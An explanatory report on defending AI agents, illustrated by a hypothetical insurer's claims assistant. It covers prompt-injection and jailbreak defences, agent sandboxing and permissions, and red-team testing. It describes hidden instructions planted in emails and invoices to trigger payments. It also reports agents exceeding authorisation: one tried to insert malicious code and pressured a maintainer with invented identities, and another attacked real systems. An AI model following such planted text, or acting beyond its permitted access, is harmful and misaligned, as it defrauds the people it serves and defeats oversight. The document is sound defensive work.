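The researchers generated 1,000 documents, each with a hidden instruction to abandon the task and reply with a single keyword. They had OpenAI models from 2023 summarise the documents or answer questions about them. Without a defence, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the hidden instruction in more than half of the summaries. A plain warning in the prompt made almost no difference, while delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% for summaries and 8% for questions, and encoding reduced it to 0% for summaries and 1.8% for questions.

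Datamarking did not reduce accuracy on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much less accurate, though GPT-4 performed well on most tests. For the hypothetical insurer's assistant, a decoding error could change a digit in a policy number, so datamarking looks safer.

These attack rates probably make the defence look stronger than it is, because every attack was a variation on one simple instruction. Hines and colleagues also warn that an attacker who learned the application's prompt could insert their own delimiters. The vendor can make this harder by choosing a symbol that ordinary text never contains and deleting any copies of it from incoming emails.

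Tests on Google's Gemini suggest that marking may not work as its inventors intended. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. The researchers found that it worked mainly by breaking up the words that prompt the model to obey. If so, the model hasn't learned to treat the email as data, and an attack whose wording survives the breaks could still succeed. The researchers expected the defence to work poorly against attacks in some languages.

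A related technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's task after every tool result, so that the model's input ends with a legitimate request. *RAISED* (2026) notes that sandwiching requires no retraining but makes the prompt longer. A vendor can add either technique in a few lines of code without access to the model's weights, and so has little reason to omit both.

### Training models to rank instructions

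A developer that controls the model can train it to give some messages more authority than others. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, proposed ranking the application's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything that arrives through a tool, such as a web page or an email.

The team trained the model on two kinds of example. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. They treated every instruction on a web page as conflicting, and used a second model, rewarded for confusing the first, to write the injections.

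Training improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's defence against attempts to extract the application's instructions by 63% and its resistance to jailbreaks by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also began to ignore or refuse some harmless requests.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the ranking rule a precise form. Start with the highest rank and work down. Let B be the set of responses that the instructions so far allow, and let C be the set that the next instruction allows. Then

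new B = B ∩ C, if at least one response belongs to both sets; otherwise B stays the same.

The model follows a lower-ranking instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-ranking one. Suppose the vendor has told the assistant to propose payments only on claims that a handler has approved. The assistant can comply if the handler asks for a reply in Welsh, but it should ignore an email's demand for payment on an unapproved claim.

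But suppose someone emails the insurer asking it to send all future letters to a new address. If no higher-ranking instruction conflicts with the request, then under the rule as written, the model should obey. Making the assistant ignore all emailed instructions would also block the requests that customers write to insurers to make. A change of address is legitimate if the policyholder requests it but fraudulent if a stranger does, and the wording may be identical. Ranking messages by type can't distinguish these cases, so the system also has to establish who wrote the email and what that person is entitled to request.

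Training a model to follow the ranking reliably is also difficult, because a model can score well by refusing anything that looks suspicious. Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, used tasks simple enough for a short program to mark, such as "output valid JSON" or "never reveal the PIN". An attacking model with no safety training wrote a conflicting message, tested it on the current version of the defending model, and revised it based on the result until its budget ran out. Training rewarded the defending model whenever its answer passed the program's check. Some tasks contained harmless requests that only looked forbidden, such as a request for a password that the application had declared not secret, and refusing these counted as a failure.

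This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, its score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so roughly one attack in eight still succeeded. The model did as well as before on science and maths questions. Its win rate against an older model in ordinary conversations fell from 71% to 66%, which would probably matter more for a general chatbot than for a claims assistant.

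### Classifiers around the model

Developers also check the main model's inputs and outputs with classifiers, which are separate models that judge whether text is an attack or a harmful answer. David C advises against lists of banned phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A trained classifier can recognise many rewordings, but it is still a predictive model, so attackers can craft inputs to fool it, as they do with image detectors. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, conclude that such filters make attacks harder, since the attacker has to deceive two models, but cannot guarantee protection.

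Anthropic places classifiers at two points. Its probes inspect tool results before the main model acts on them. In some products, a setting called auto mode adds a second classifier, which checks the model's proposed actions and blocks those that look dangerous. For an instruction hidden in a repair estimate to work at the insurer, the probe would have to miss it, the model would have to follow it, and the second classifier would have to allow the resulting payment proposal.

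The combination can be very effective. Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, in 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, 31.5% of the attempts succeeded. With auto mode on, only one of the 1,290 attempts succeeded, so the classifiers stopped all but one of the roughly 400 attacks that would have succeeded against the model alone.

Probes were less effective without the second classifier. In coding tests, they cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%, but only from 0.45% to 0.41% against Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. The few attacks that get past a strong model may also be the hardest for a probe to detect. If so, multiplying the layers' failure rates would understate the risk of a successful attack.

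Checking the output is especially useful against jailbreaks, because a user can disguise a request in many ways but the answer usually has to be readable to be useful. If a claims handler tricked the assistant into drafting a threatening letter, a classifier that checked the finished letter could catch it however the handler had worded the request. The classifier might also block some stern but lawful letters about unpaid premiums, which a supervisor would then have to release.

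OpenAI combines trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of abuse. Since GPT-5.6, its safeguards have included classifiers that look for cyber abuse in the model's internal activity instead of its text. It has also trained its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, to refuse a wider range of requests from users it considers high-risk.

A vendor that rents a model may not get all of these layers. Anthropic runs probes in many of its own products and offers auto mode in only some, so the claims vendor should ask which safeguards apply to the interface it pays for.

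### What the developers' own figures show

Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that adaptive attacks bypass published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Anthropic cites their paper to explain why a good score on a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded in recent tests. The GPT-6 Astra figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and, for jailbreaks, from a separate OpenAI post. The Claude figures are for Opus 5 with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

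| Model and test | Who built and ran the test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, 28 scenarios with coding, desktop and other tools | The security firm Gray Swan built it with UK and US government institutes and AI developers; Anthropic ran it | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's attack tool | 0.56%, or 0.18% with probes |
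| Claude Opus 5, operating a computer's screen | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's attack tool | 0.54%, or 0.25% with probes |
| Claude Opus 5, web browsing | Anthropic, with attacks by professional testers | 3.70%, or 0% with auto mode |
| GPT-6 Astra, indirect injection | OpenAI, with its own automated attacker | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra, users overriding the application's instructions | OpenAI, with its own automated attacker | 0.01% |
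| GPT-6 Astra, jailbreaks for cyber attacks | OpenAI | 8.5% |

Resistance has improved. On the first test in the table, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. OpenAI's resistance figure for indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

Results vary greatly with the setting. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. A buyer should look for a figure from a product that resembles its own. For the insurer, that means a product that reads emails and calls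 tools, so a coding score is of little use.

Readers can't use the table to rank the two companies, because the companies tested with different attacks. Anthropic did run the Gray Swan test on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and reported a 20.0% attack success rate within 15 attempts, but that result doesn't cover Astra, which came out later.

Every figure comes from the company that sells the model, even where outsiders built the test, and some of the methods favour the seller. The coding test used an attack tool refined against earlier models, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, then used GPT-Red's attacks to measure Astra's resistance to prompt injection. One set of OpenAI's jailbreak tests was fairer because half the prompts came from an attacker not used in training.

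Other test choices make the models look more vulnerable than they would be in use. Anthropic's attackers could practise on the test scenarios and make many attempts, but a real attacker seldom knows how a company has set up its product, and each attempt risks detection. OpenAI's jailbreak tests measure the model without the classifiers that protect its products.

Even at the best of these rates, 0.2% per attempt, an insurer that received 1,000 emails with hidden instructions could expect about two to work. The damage from those two would depend on what the assistant can do.

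### Designs that limit what injected text can cause

David C advises designers to focus on deterministic safeguards, which ordinary software enforces regardless of the model's output. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, from organisations including IBM, Google and ETH Zurich, start from the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger an action that could do harm.

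The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on an earlier proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two models. A privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that can't use tools.

Suppose a claims handler selects an email and tells the assistant, "Let this customer know what their excess is." A system built like CaMeL would proceed as follows:

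1. The privileged model reads the handler's request, but not the email, and writes a short program:

```
email  = open_selected_email()
number = reader("find the policy number", email)
policy = look_up_policy(number)
reply  = fill_template("your excess", policy)
send(reply, policy.registered_address)
```

2. Ordinary software runs the program one line at a time.
3. At the second line, the software passes the email to the quarantined model, here named "reader".
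4. The software stores the reader's answer under the name "number". The privileged model can refer to that name but never sees what it stands for.
5. The software puts the stored value into the policy search, fills in the template and sends the letter.

Hidden text in the email can't add a payment, because the program was complete before any model read the email. It can still make the model that reads the email return a wrong value, such as another customer's policy number. In this program the damage would be small, since the letter goes to the address registered on that policy. If the program replied to the sender instead, a fraudster could learn someone else's excess. The vendor therefore still needs ordinary checks on values, such as a rule that the policy must belong to the verified sender.

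Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a design like CaMeL, which makes data flow explicit, could also help people check an agent's actions. Microsoft's FIDES takes a related approach, tracking information flow to block indirect injection deterministically, as described in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

This design is less flexible, because the privileged model has to plan before the email is read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant that follows its owner's instructions to lose little. A shared claims inbox is harder to handle, because nobody has given an instruction when an email arrives and the right response depends on what the customer wrote. The vendor could have the quarantined model sort each email into one of eight categories and write a program for each category in advance. Hidden text could then only put the email in the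 wrong category or corrupt a value. Emails that fit no category would go to a person.

CaMeL is an example of "code-then-execute", one of six design patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Outside data can do nothing; a user's own text may select the wrong action |
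| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads outside data | Change the details of a planned action, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer for its own document |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model directs a quarantined one and handles its answers by name only | Corrupt those answers |
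| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program, which ordinary software runs | Corrupt the values that the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, but not the wording of the reply |

Map-reduce suits the repair estimates. One model could read each estimate and return only the total, and the software would reject anything that wasn't a number. Hidden text could then do no more than change the total, for example by making the model report £4,800 for a £1,800 repair. A dishonest garage could do the same by writing £4,800 on the estimate, and insurers already check for inflated estimates.

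Context-minimisation mainly defends against users. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount, the system turns the request into a database search, then deletes the customer's message. The model writes its reply from the search results alone.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend asking a person to confirm sensitive actions, whichever design pattern a company uses. But tired or overloaded reviewers approve things they shouldn't, and even a careful reviewer can miss confidential data that a compromised model has hidden in a reply using invisible characters.

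All six patterns make an agent less general. For example, a model that analyses a database without reading the results can't judge whether they answer the question. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because they think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. For a claims product, which does a few tasks thousands of times, the loss of generality seems worth accepting.

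The patterns do much less against jailbreaks. The text of a threatening letter is itself harmful, so limiting the model's tools does not prevent the harm. An action-selector that can only choose from prepared letters would prevent it, but an insurer that needs only prepared letters has little need for a model that can write.

### A hostile email and the privilege-drop rule

David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An insurer wouldn't let a stranger propose payments, so a model that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to propose them either.

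Suppose the insurer receives an email from an unknown address with a repair estimate attached. The estimate contains hidden instructions for the assistant to propose a payment of £4,800 and include the garage's other customers in its reply. If the assistant has all its usual tools and the marking, training and classifiers all fail, it will do both.

Under the rule, software checks who wrote the email before the assistant opens it, and removes the tools which that person could not use directly. The insurer might set the permissions like this:

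| Tool | A handler's own request | Email from a verified policyholder | Email from a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a document to a claim | Any claim | Own claim | Only to a queue for checking |
| Look up a policy | Any policy | Own policy | No |
| Draft a reply | Yes | Yes | Standard acknowledgement only |
| Propose a payment | Yes | No | No |

The model may still follow the hidden text, but any call to propose a payment will fail because the tool isn't available. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a company that monitors failed tool calls may detect the attack early.

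The vendor has to apply the rule to everyone whose words are in the prompt. When a verified policyholder forwards a garage's estimate, the assistant should keep only the permissions that both the policyholder and the garage have. The sender's address isn't enough to verify a policyholder, because anyone can forge it. Customers could instead send documents through an account that requires a login.

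The restriction must also apply to anything the assistant writes from the stranger's text. If the assistant summarises the hostile email and saves the summary in the claim file, the stranger's instruction may survive in it. A handler who later opens the file would give that instruction to a model with full privileges. The software should therefore label the summary as based on a stranger's text, or save only restricted fields such as a date and an amount.

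Ordinary software has to enforce these restrictions. If the vendor only tells the model not to propose payments after reading an outsider's email, the defence depends on the model obeying, which is what the attacker is trying to prevent.

Under this rule, the assistant can no longer go straight from an email to a proposed payment, a feature the insurer probably wanted when it bought the product. A handler has to start each payment in a fresh session, where the model receives only the claim number, the approved amount and the account details from the insurer's own records. If that takes two minutes for each of 200 claims a day, handlers spend nearly seven hours a day on it. The insurer could reasonably relax the rule for verified policyholders with claims under £200, where a successful injection would cost less than the checks.

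## How are the actions of AI agents limited?

Removing an assistant's payment tool when it reads a stranger's email protects the insurer against the stranger, but not against the agent's own mistakes or harmful short cuts. Under UK guidance, companies should decide how far an agent may act without human involvement, and then confine it with controls that don't depend on the model's judgement. These controls can limit the damage from one failure, but they take staff time, and a badly maintained one may stop working without anyone noticing.

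### From wrong answers to wrong acts

A language model only produces text. In an agent, ordinary software finds tool calls in that text, such as `propose_payment(claim=20417, amount=1800)`, and carries them out. If a chatbot writes £18,000 instead of £1,800 in a summary, the handler who reads it may notice before any money is paid. If the same mistake appears in a tool call, the software acts on it, and the agent may base its next steps on the result.

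Agents can also follow instructions too literally. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NCSC co-wrote, gives the example of an agent whose job is to maximise a system's uptime. It might disable security updates because they require a restart.

In another of its examples, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent relies on and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs attribute these actions to a trusted agent, so the company is slow to notice. Narrower permissions would have limited the loss, while a better model might not have prevented the attack.

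### The May and August advice

Cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US released the joint guidance on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026). They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They list more than 100 recommended practices without ranking them, so a small vendor gets little help deciding where to start.

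Under a strict reading, this advice rules out the hypothetical insurer's assistant, because claim files contain personal data and payments are not low-risk. But the agencies also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if nobody used agents for them. They probably expect companies to start with minor tasks and expand an agent's role as they learn how it behaves.

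The NCSC published its own interim advice on 20 August, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice followed several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents, many of them undergoing security tests, acted without authorisation and in some cases broke into other organisations' systems. The August advice leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept and to choose controls to match, rather than limiting all agents to low-risk tasks.

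The NCSC plans to replace the August advice with formal guidance, but apparently had not done so by the start of December. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* shows that the NCSC's 24 November advice on agents was about defending a company against attackers' agents, not controlling the company's own.

### How much autonomy?

Turner describes the NCSC's three levels of human oversight in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the agent acts without review. Heaton (2026) points out in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* that the choice of level determines how strong the other controls need to be.

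An agent can have a different level for each kind of action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend sorting actions by their likely impact and by how easily someone could undo them. The insurer's assistant could file a document without review, because a handler can move it later, but a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, because an attacker could try to persuade the agent that a payment doesn't need it.

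Supervision works only if the supervisor can keep up. If an agent misfiles 600 documents a minute and someone notices after five minutes, there are 3,000 to put back. A company that wants a human on the loop should therefore slow the agent down or delay its actions long enough for someone to cancel them.

It is also hard to know in advance which actions are safe. The lowest-risk defensive security tasks to automate often involve advising a person instead of changing a system, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. But Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, said in September that researchers still need to find ways to prove that "low risk" actions really are low-risk. Under the NCSC's August advice, companies can begin cautiously by running agents during office hours, when more people are watching, and allow night and weekend work once the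 controls have proved effective.

The operator should also write down what the agent may do, what it must never do and when it should stop and ask. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the software may compress earlier parts, and an instruction such as "never change a customer's bank details" could disappear. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions, but not relying on them alone.

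### Sandboxes and the NCSC's two scales

The NCSC advises running every agent in a sandbox, an environment where a program can reach only the files, tools and connections its operator permits. For especially risky work, it considers the most robust option to be a disconnected environment, where the operator has downloaded the necessary tools and information beforehand.

Agents that need a connection should start with no network access, and the operator should then add only the required services to an allowlist. The network blocks everything else. If the operator needs finer control, it can send traffic through a proxy, a program that inspects each request before passing it on. A proxy that can interpret requests to the insurer's policy database could let the assistant read a record but hold any attempt to change one until a person approves it.

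The NCSC has one scale for network restrictions and another for compute isolation, which is the separation between the agent and other programs on the same machines. Turner reports the two ends of each scale.

| Scale | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Network restrictions (four levels) | Unrestricted network access | No external network access, and a model that runs locally |
| Compute isolation | The agent runs beside other workloads without isolation | The agent has dedicated hardware, separate from other workloads |

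An allowlist presumably puts a system near the middle of the network scale. The insurer can't reach the top while it rents its language model, because it has to send every prompt to the AI company. To get there, it would need a model it could run itself, which might be less capable or more expensive.

Containers and virtual machines are intermediate options on the compute scale. Containers on the same computer share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let an agent escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent would have to break through another layer to reach the host. NVIDIA recommends this kind of separation in its security advice for AI coding tools.

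A high score on one scale doesn't make up for a low score on the other. An agent on dedicated hardware could still email every policyholder if it had open internet access, and an agent with no network access could still damage the payments database if it ran on the same machine without isolation.

A sandbox also can't prevent an agent from misusing access that its operator meant it to have. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, deliberately allowed internet access in its cyber tests. One agent used it to try to insert malicious code into an open-source project, and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who caught the code and rejected it. The agent had not escaped its sandbox, so stronger isolation from the host would not have prevented this, though restricting its internet access to a short allowlist might have.

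Even a short allowlist can permit more than its author intended. GitLab, which sells a platform for software developers, warns that an agent that takes over an allowed service also gains that service's connections. For example, if the insurer's assistant can use a document converter that fetches files from the web, an attacker who controls the assistant might reach the web through the converter.

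### Identity and credentials

The NCSC advises giving each agent its own identity, separate from those of employees and other systems. If the insurer's assistant used a handler's login, nobody could tell from the logs whether the assistant or the handler had proposed a payment, and blocking the assistant would lock the handler out too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend keeping a register of approved agents and denying access to any agent that isn't on it.

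An agent proves its identity with credentials, such as a secret key or a logged-in session. The NCSC counts every credential an agent can use as part of the agent's "blast radius", meaning what a failure could damage, and recommends that each expire as soon as practical. An attacker who steals a key that lasts five minutes and opens only one claim has little time to use it and little to gain, whereas a key that lasts a year would let them return throughout that time.

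Companies can also keep keys away from the agent. The agent sends its request without a key, and a proxy adds the key before forwarding it. Text hidden in an email can't make the agent reveal the key, because the agent never has it. But such text could still make the agent send a harmful request, to which the proxy would add a valid key. The proxy therefore has to check what each request would do.

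Permissions can also go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer-support agent whose software checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who later takes over its scheduling component can use the old permissions to reach account functions, then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend checking permissions on every request and preventing agents from changing their own privileges. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* makes the same argument about payments. An agent should never get permission to take an action just because the action is useful for its task.

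### Stopping an agent

The NCSC wants organisations to be able to halt an agent's activity immediately. Ending the agent's process may not be enough, because the agent may have started other agents or scheduled work for later. The NCSC therefore recommends controls that quickly restrict network access and cut the connection to the model. Neither the agent nor any others that depend on the model can choose another step without it.

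Someone has to prepare for stopping an agent. If all the vendor's products use one account with the AI company, cutting off that account stops all of them, so staff may hesitate to do it. A separate account for the payment assistant would make the decision easier. The insurer would also have to cancel the assistant's credentials and freeze any queued payments, since stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already requested.

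The NCSC recommends naming the people responsible for an agent's activity. These should include someone on each shift who can use the emergency stop without asking permission. Handlers also need to be able to process claims by hand while the assistant is off. If the insurer has cut too many staff for that, the person on duty will be under pressure to leave the assistant running.

Outsiders may notice a problem with an agent before its operator does. The NCSC advises companies to make their agents' traffic easy to trace, for example by using network addresses that anyone can look up, so that an affected organisation knows whom to contact.

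### The insurer's payment assistant

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what passes between them. The vendor could split the assistant in two. A reading agent opens a garage's invoice and returns only a claim number and a total. A payment agent compares the total with the insurer's own records and proposes a payment. The settings might look like this:

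| Control | Reading agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Files documents under supervision; a handler approves replies | A handler approves every payment |
| Network | Mail store, policy records and the rented model | Claim records, payment queue and the rented model |
| Computing | A virtual machine that the software deletes after each email | A separate virtual machine, which the software deletes after each claim |
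| Credentials | One email and the records its sender may see, for five minutes | One claim and one payment proposal, for five minutes |
| Person responsible | Claims manager on duty | Claims manager on duty |
| Emergency stop | Cuts the network, the model connection and credentials | Does the same and freezes the payment queue |

Deleting the virtual machine after each email also stops hidden instructions in one message from affecting the next. Ordinary software should reject any proposal that would take total payments above the approved amount or that names a bank account not already on the claim.

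If hidden text takes complete control of the reading agent and inflates the total, the insurer can lose at most the difference between the approved amount and the true bill. That would be £600 if the insurer had approved £1,800 for £1,200 of work. The reading agent could also put personal data into a draft reply, and the handler might not notice.

A mistake that affects every claim could cost far more. If the AI company updates its model and the new version treats unfinished repairs as complete, the payment agent may propose hundreds of early payments, each within its own limit. A daily cap on the total helps only a little, because it must exceed the insurer's normal daily payments. If the insurer normally makes 200 payments a day averaging £1,500, the cap must be above £300,000.

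A cap is more useful if the insurer drops the approval step for verified policyholders' claims under £200. If the insurer limits these payments to a total of £5,000 a day, an agent that fails completely can pay out at most £10,000 over the weekend, even if nobody checks until Monday.

None of these settings prevents every loss. An agent that is working correctly will still pay a fraudster who stages damage and files a convincing claim. Someone who takes over a policyholder's account could change the bank details and claim later, and each step would look legitimate. To guard against this, the insurer would need to confirm new bank details by phone or wait a few days before paying into a new account.

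These limits leave the payment agent with few decisions to make. If an invoice matches the approved estimate, ordinary software can propose the payment without a language model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest considering such alternatives for repetitive tasks, or dropping low-value steps. The insurer might keep the agent for invoices that don't match, such as one a garage has split into two bills, because the agent could save a handler some searching.

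### What the controls cost

People who approve hundreds of correct requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Suppose the payment agent makes 200 proposals a day on 250 days a year, and one in 500 is wrong. That gives 100 wrong proposals a year out of 50,000. If handlers catch 80% of them, 20 wrong payments go out. If their attention fades and they catch only 40%, 60 go out, even though a human approval is on record for every payment.

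Asking for approval less often is a better remedy than letting one approval cover later actions of the same kind. NVIDIA rejects reusing approvals for actions that would otherwise break a sandbox's rules. An agent with permission for one harmless network connection could use it for a harmful one. If software instead settles the invoices that match and handlers see only the 20 a day that don't, the handlers have more time for each and more reason to expect a mistake.

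Approval also causes delay. If no handler works at the weekend, a proposal the agent makes on Friday evening waits until Monday, so a customer may wait longer for a courtesy car or a repair. Monitoring has to continue for as long as the agent runs. Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, quoted in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, calls the NCSC's advice to monitor agents like users "the part nobody budgets for". Checkmarx sells security products, but the cost is real because an agent that works all night needs someone who can respond at night.

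Sandboxes are hard to maintain because a broken one can look like a working one. If the sandbox in GitLab's product can't start, the agent's task runs unprotected by default, and the only sign is a warning in the log. GitLab has added a setting that makes the task fail instead, though it can't guarantee isolation for customers who supply their own software images. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that systems fail safely by default, so a company using a product like this should turn the setting on.

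Operators can also be wrong about what a sandbox blocks. Sophos' *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* describes one of the 2026 incidents, in which Anthropic's model Claude was told during a hacking exercise that it had no internet access. A configuration mistake had left it connected, and it attacked real systems as if they were part of the exercise. Anthropic has found that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at getting round restrictions in ways nobody anticipated. A sandbox that contained an earlier model may therefore not contain its replacement, so the vendor should check the sandbox again whenever the AI company changes the model.

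Buyers have had no common way to compare sandboxes. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, recommends a public scheme from March 2026 that scores seven layers, including network, files and credentials. Each layer gets up to four points for strength. A restriction that the agent's process can ignore scores 1, one that software enforces but an operator could change scores 2, and one that the kernel enforces irreversibly scores 3. The scheme is still under review, but it adds a measure of enforcement strength to the NCSC's network scale. Two vendors could both claim to deny connections by default, even if one relies on a setting that the agent can bypass. The insurer could ask each vendor to have its agent attempt a forbidden connection and show which part of the system blocked it.

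## How are defences tested before release and monitored afterwards?

Testers attack a copy of the product as a well-informed attacker would, count how often they succeed, and attack again after each fix. Even if every test attack fails, others may still succeed, so the company also has to monitor the live product and be ready to undo an attack's effects. Available certificates can't replace test results because they cover only a supplier's management or a testing firm's competence, and a product can be easy to attack even if both are good.

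### A security test, step by step

The hypothetical insurer hires a security firm to test its claims assistant. Handlers approve most payments, but the assistant can pay verified policyholders' claims under £200 without their approval. The insurer wants to know whether a policyholder could use hidden text to get paid for damage the policy doesn't cover.

The firm and the insurer first agree on the scope. Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, reports that CREST, a non-profit body that accredits security-testing companies, wants tests to cover the whole system, including the prompts, data sources, memory, tools and any other system that the AI's output affects. The firm therefore needs a working copy of the product, with invented policyholders and a dummy payment queue. Before the first attack, the firm should confirm that the copy is isolated, to avoid an incident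 like the one in the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) cyber tests. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that the institute has since tightened its test environment, though some of that work remains.

Next they decide who the attacker is, in this case a policyholder who can send any number of emails but can't see the assistant's instructions. The testers may still ask to see those instructions and to switch off the defences one at a time, because they have only two weeks and real attackers have no deadline. AI companies have given AISI this kind of access. OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with certain guardrails removed, and internal policy guidance. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that deeper access helped government testers find more sophisticated flaws.

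The testers then attack the product with its defences off to measure how much the defences contribute. They also run several hundred legitimate emails through the defended product and count how many it blocks, because a product that blocked everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

After that they attack the defended product, first with published attacks and then with adaptive ones, which they design to beat its particular defences. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

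| Test | Attempts | Wrongful payments | Honest emails blocked, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences off | 300 | 96 | 0 |
| Defences on, published attacks | 300 | 0 | 10 |
| Defences on, adaptive attacks | 300 | 6 | 10 |
| After a fix, new adaptive attacks | 300 | 2 | 14 |

If the firm had tested only with published attacks, the insurer would have thought its defences were close to perfect. Developers often train models and filters on the same public collections of attacks that testers use. A filter could learn to recognise every attack in a collection by its wording and still miss a new one. Real attackers also change their approach when an attack fails, and testing with a fixed list doesn't reproduce this.

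An adaptive tester can work on one layer at a time. They look for hidden instructions that the model follows with the filter off, and separately for wording that the filter lets through. Then they combine the two and revise the combined attack each time the complete product blocks it. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) also suggests testing components separately and then combining the results, because testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical.

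Software can do much of the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates them against the best-defended systems. A test report should state how much time and computing the testers used, because a £50 search that finds nothing is weak evidence about an attacker who would spend £5,000.

The testers also have to define what counts as a successful attack. They should score this one by checking whether a payment reaches the queue, because the assistant may write "I will arrange payment" without sending one, or refuse in its reply and send one anyway. Jailbreaks are harder to score, because someone has to judge whether a letter is threatening. Testers often use another language model as the judge, and they should mark a sample by hand to find out how often it is wrong.

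Testers of the damage grader may have thousands of photographs but no correct grades to compare its answers with. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (2024) lists two methods that can help. In differential testing, testers give the same input to two systems and investigate any disagreement. The second method uses metamorphic relations, which are rules about how the answers to related inputs should compare. For example, a photograph of a dented bumper and its mirror image should get the same grade, whatever that grade is.

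If all six successful adaptive attacks worked because the software treats text in PDF attachments as the policyholder's own words, the vendor should fix that fault instead of blocking the six wordings. The firm then needs to test the fix with new attacks, because a fix that only recognised the old ones would pass if the firm reused them. It also needs to rerun the honest emails, since a stricter filter may block more of them.

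Under the testing framework *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, senior owners and governance boards then decide whether the product is safe enough to release.

### What the numbers can prove

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

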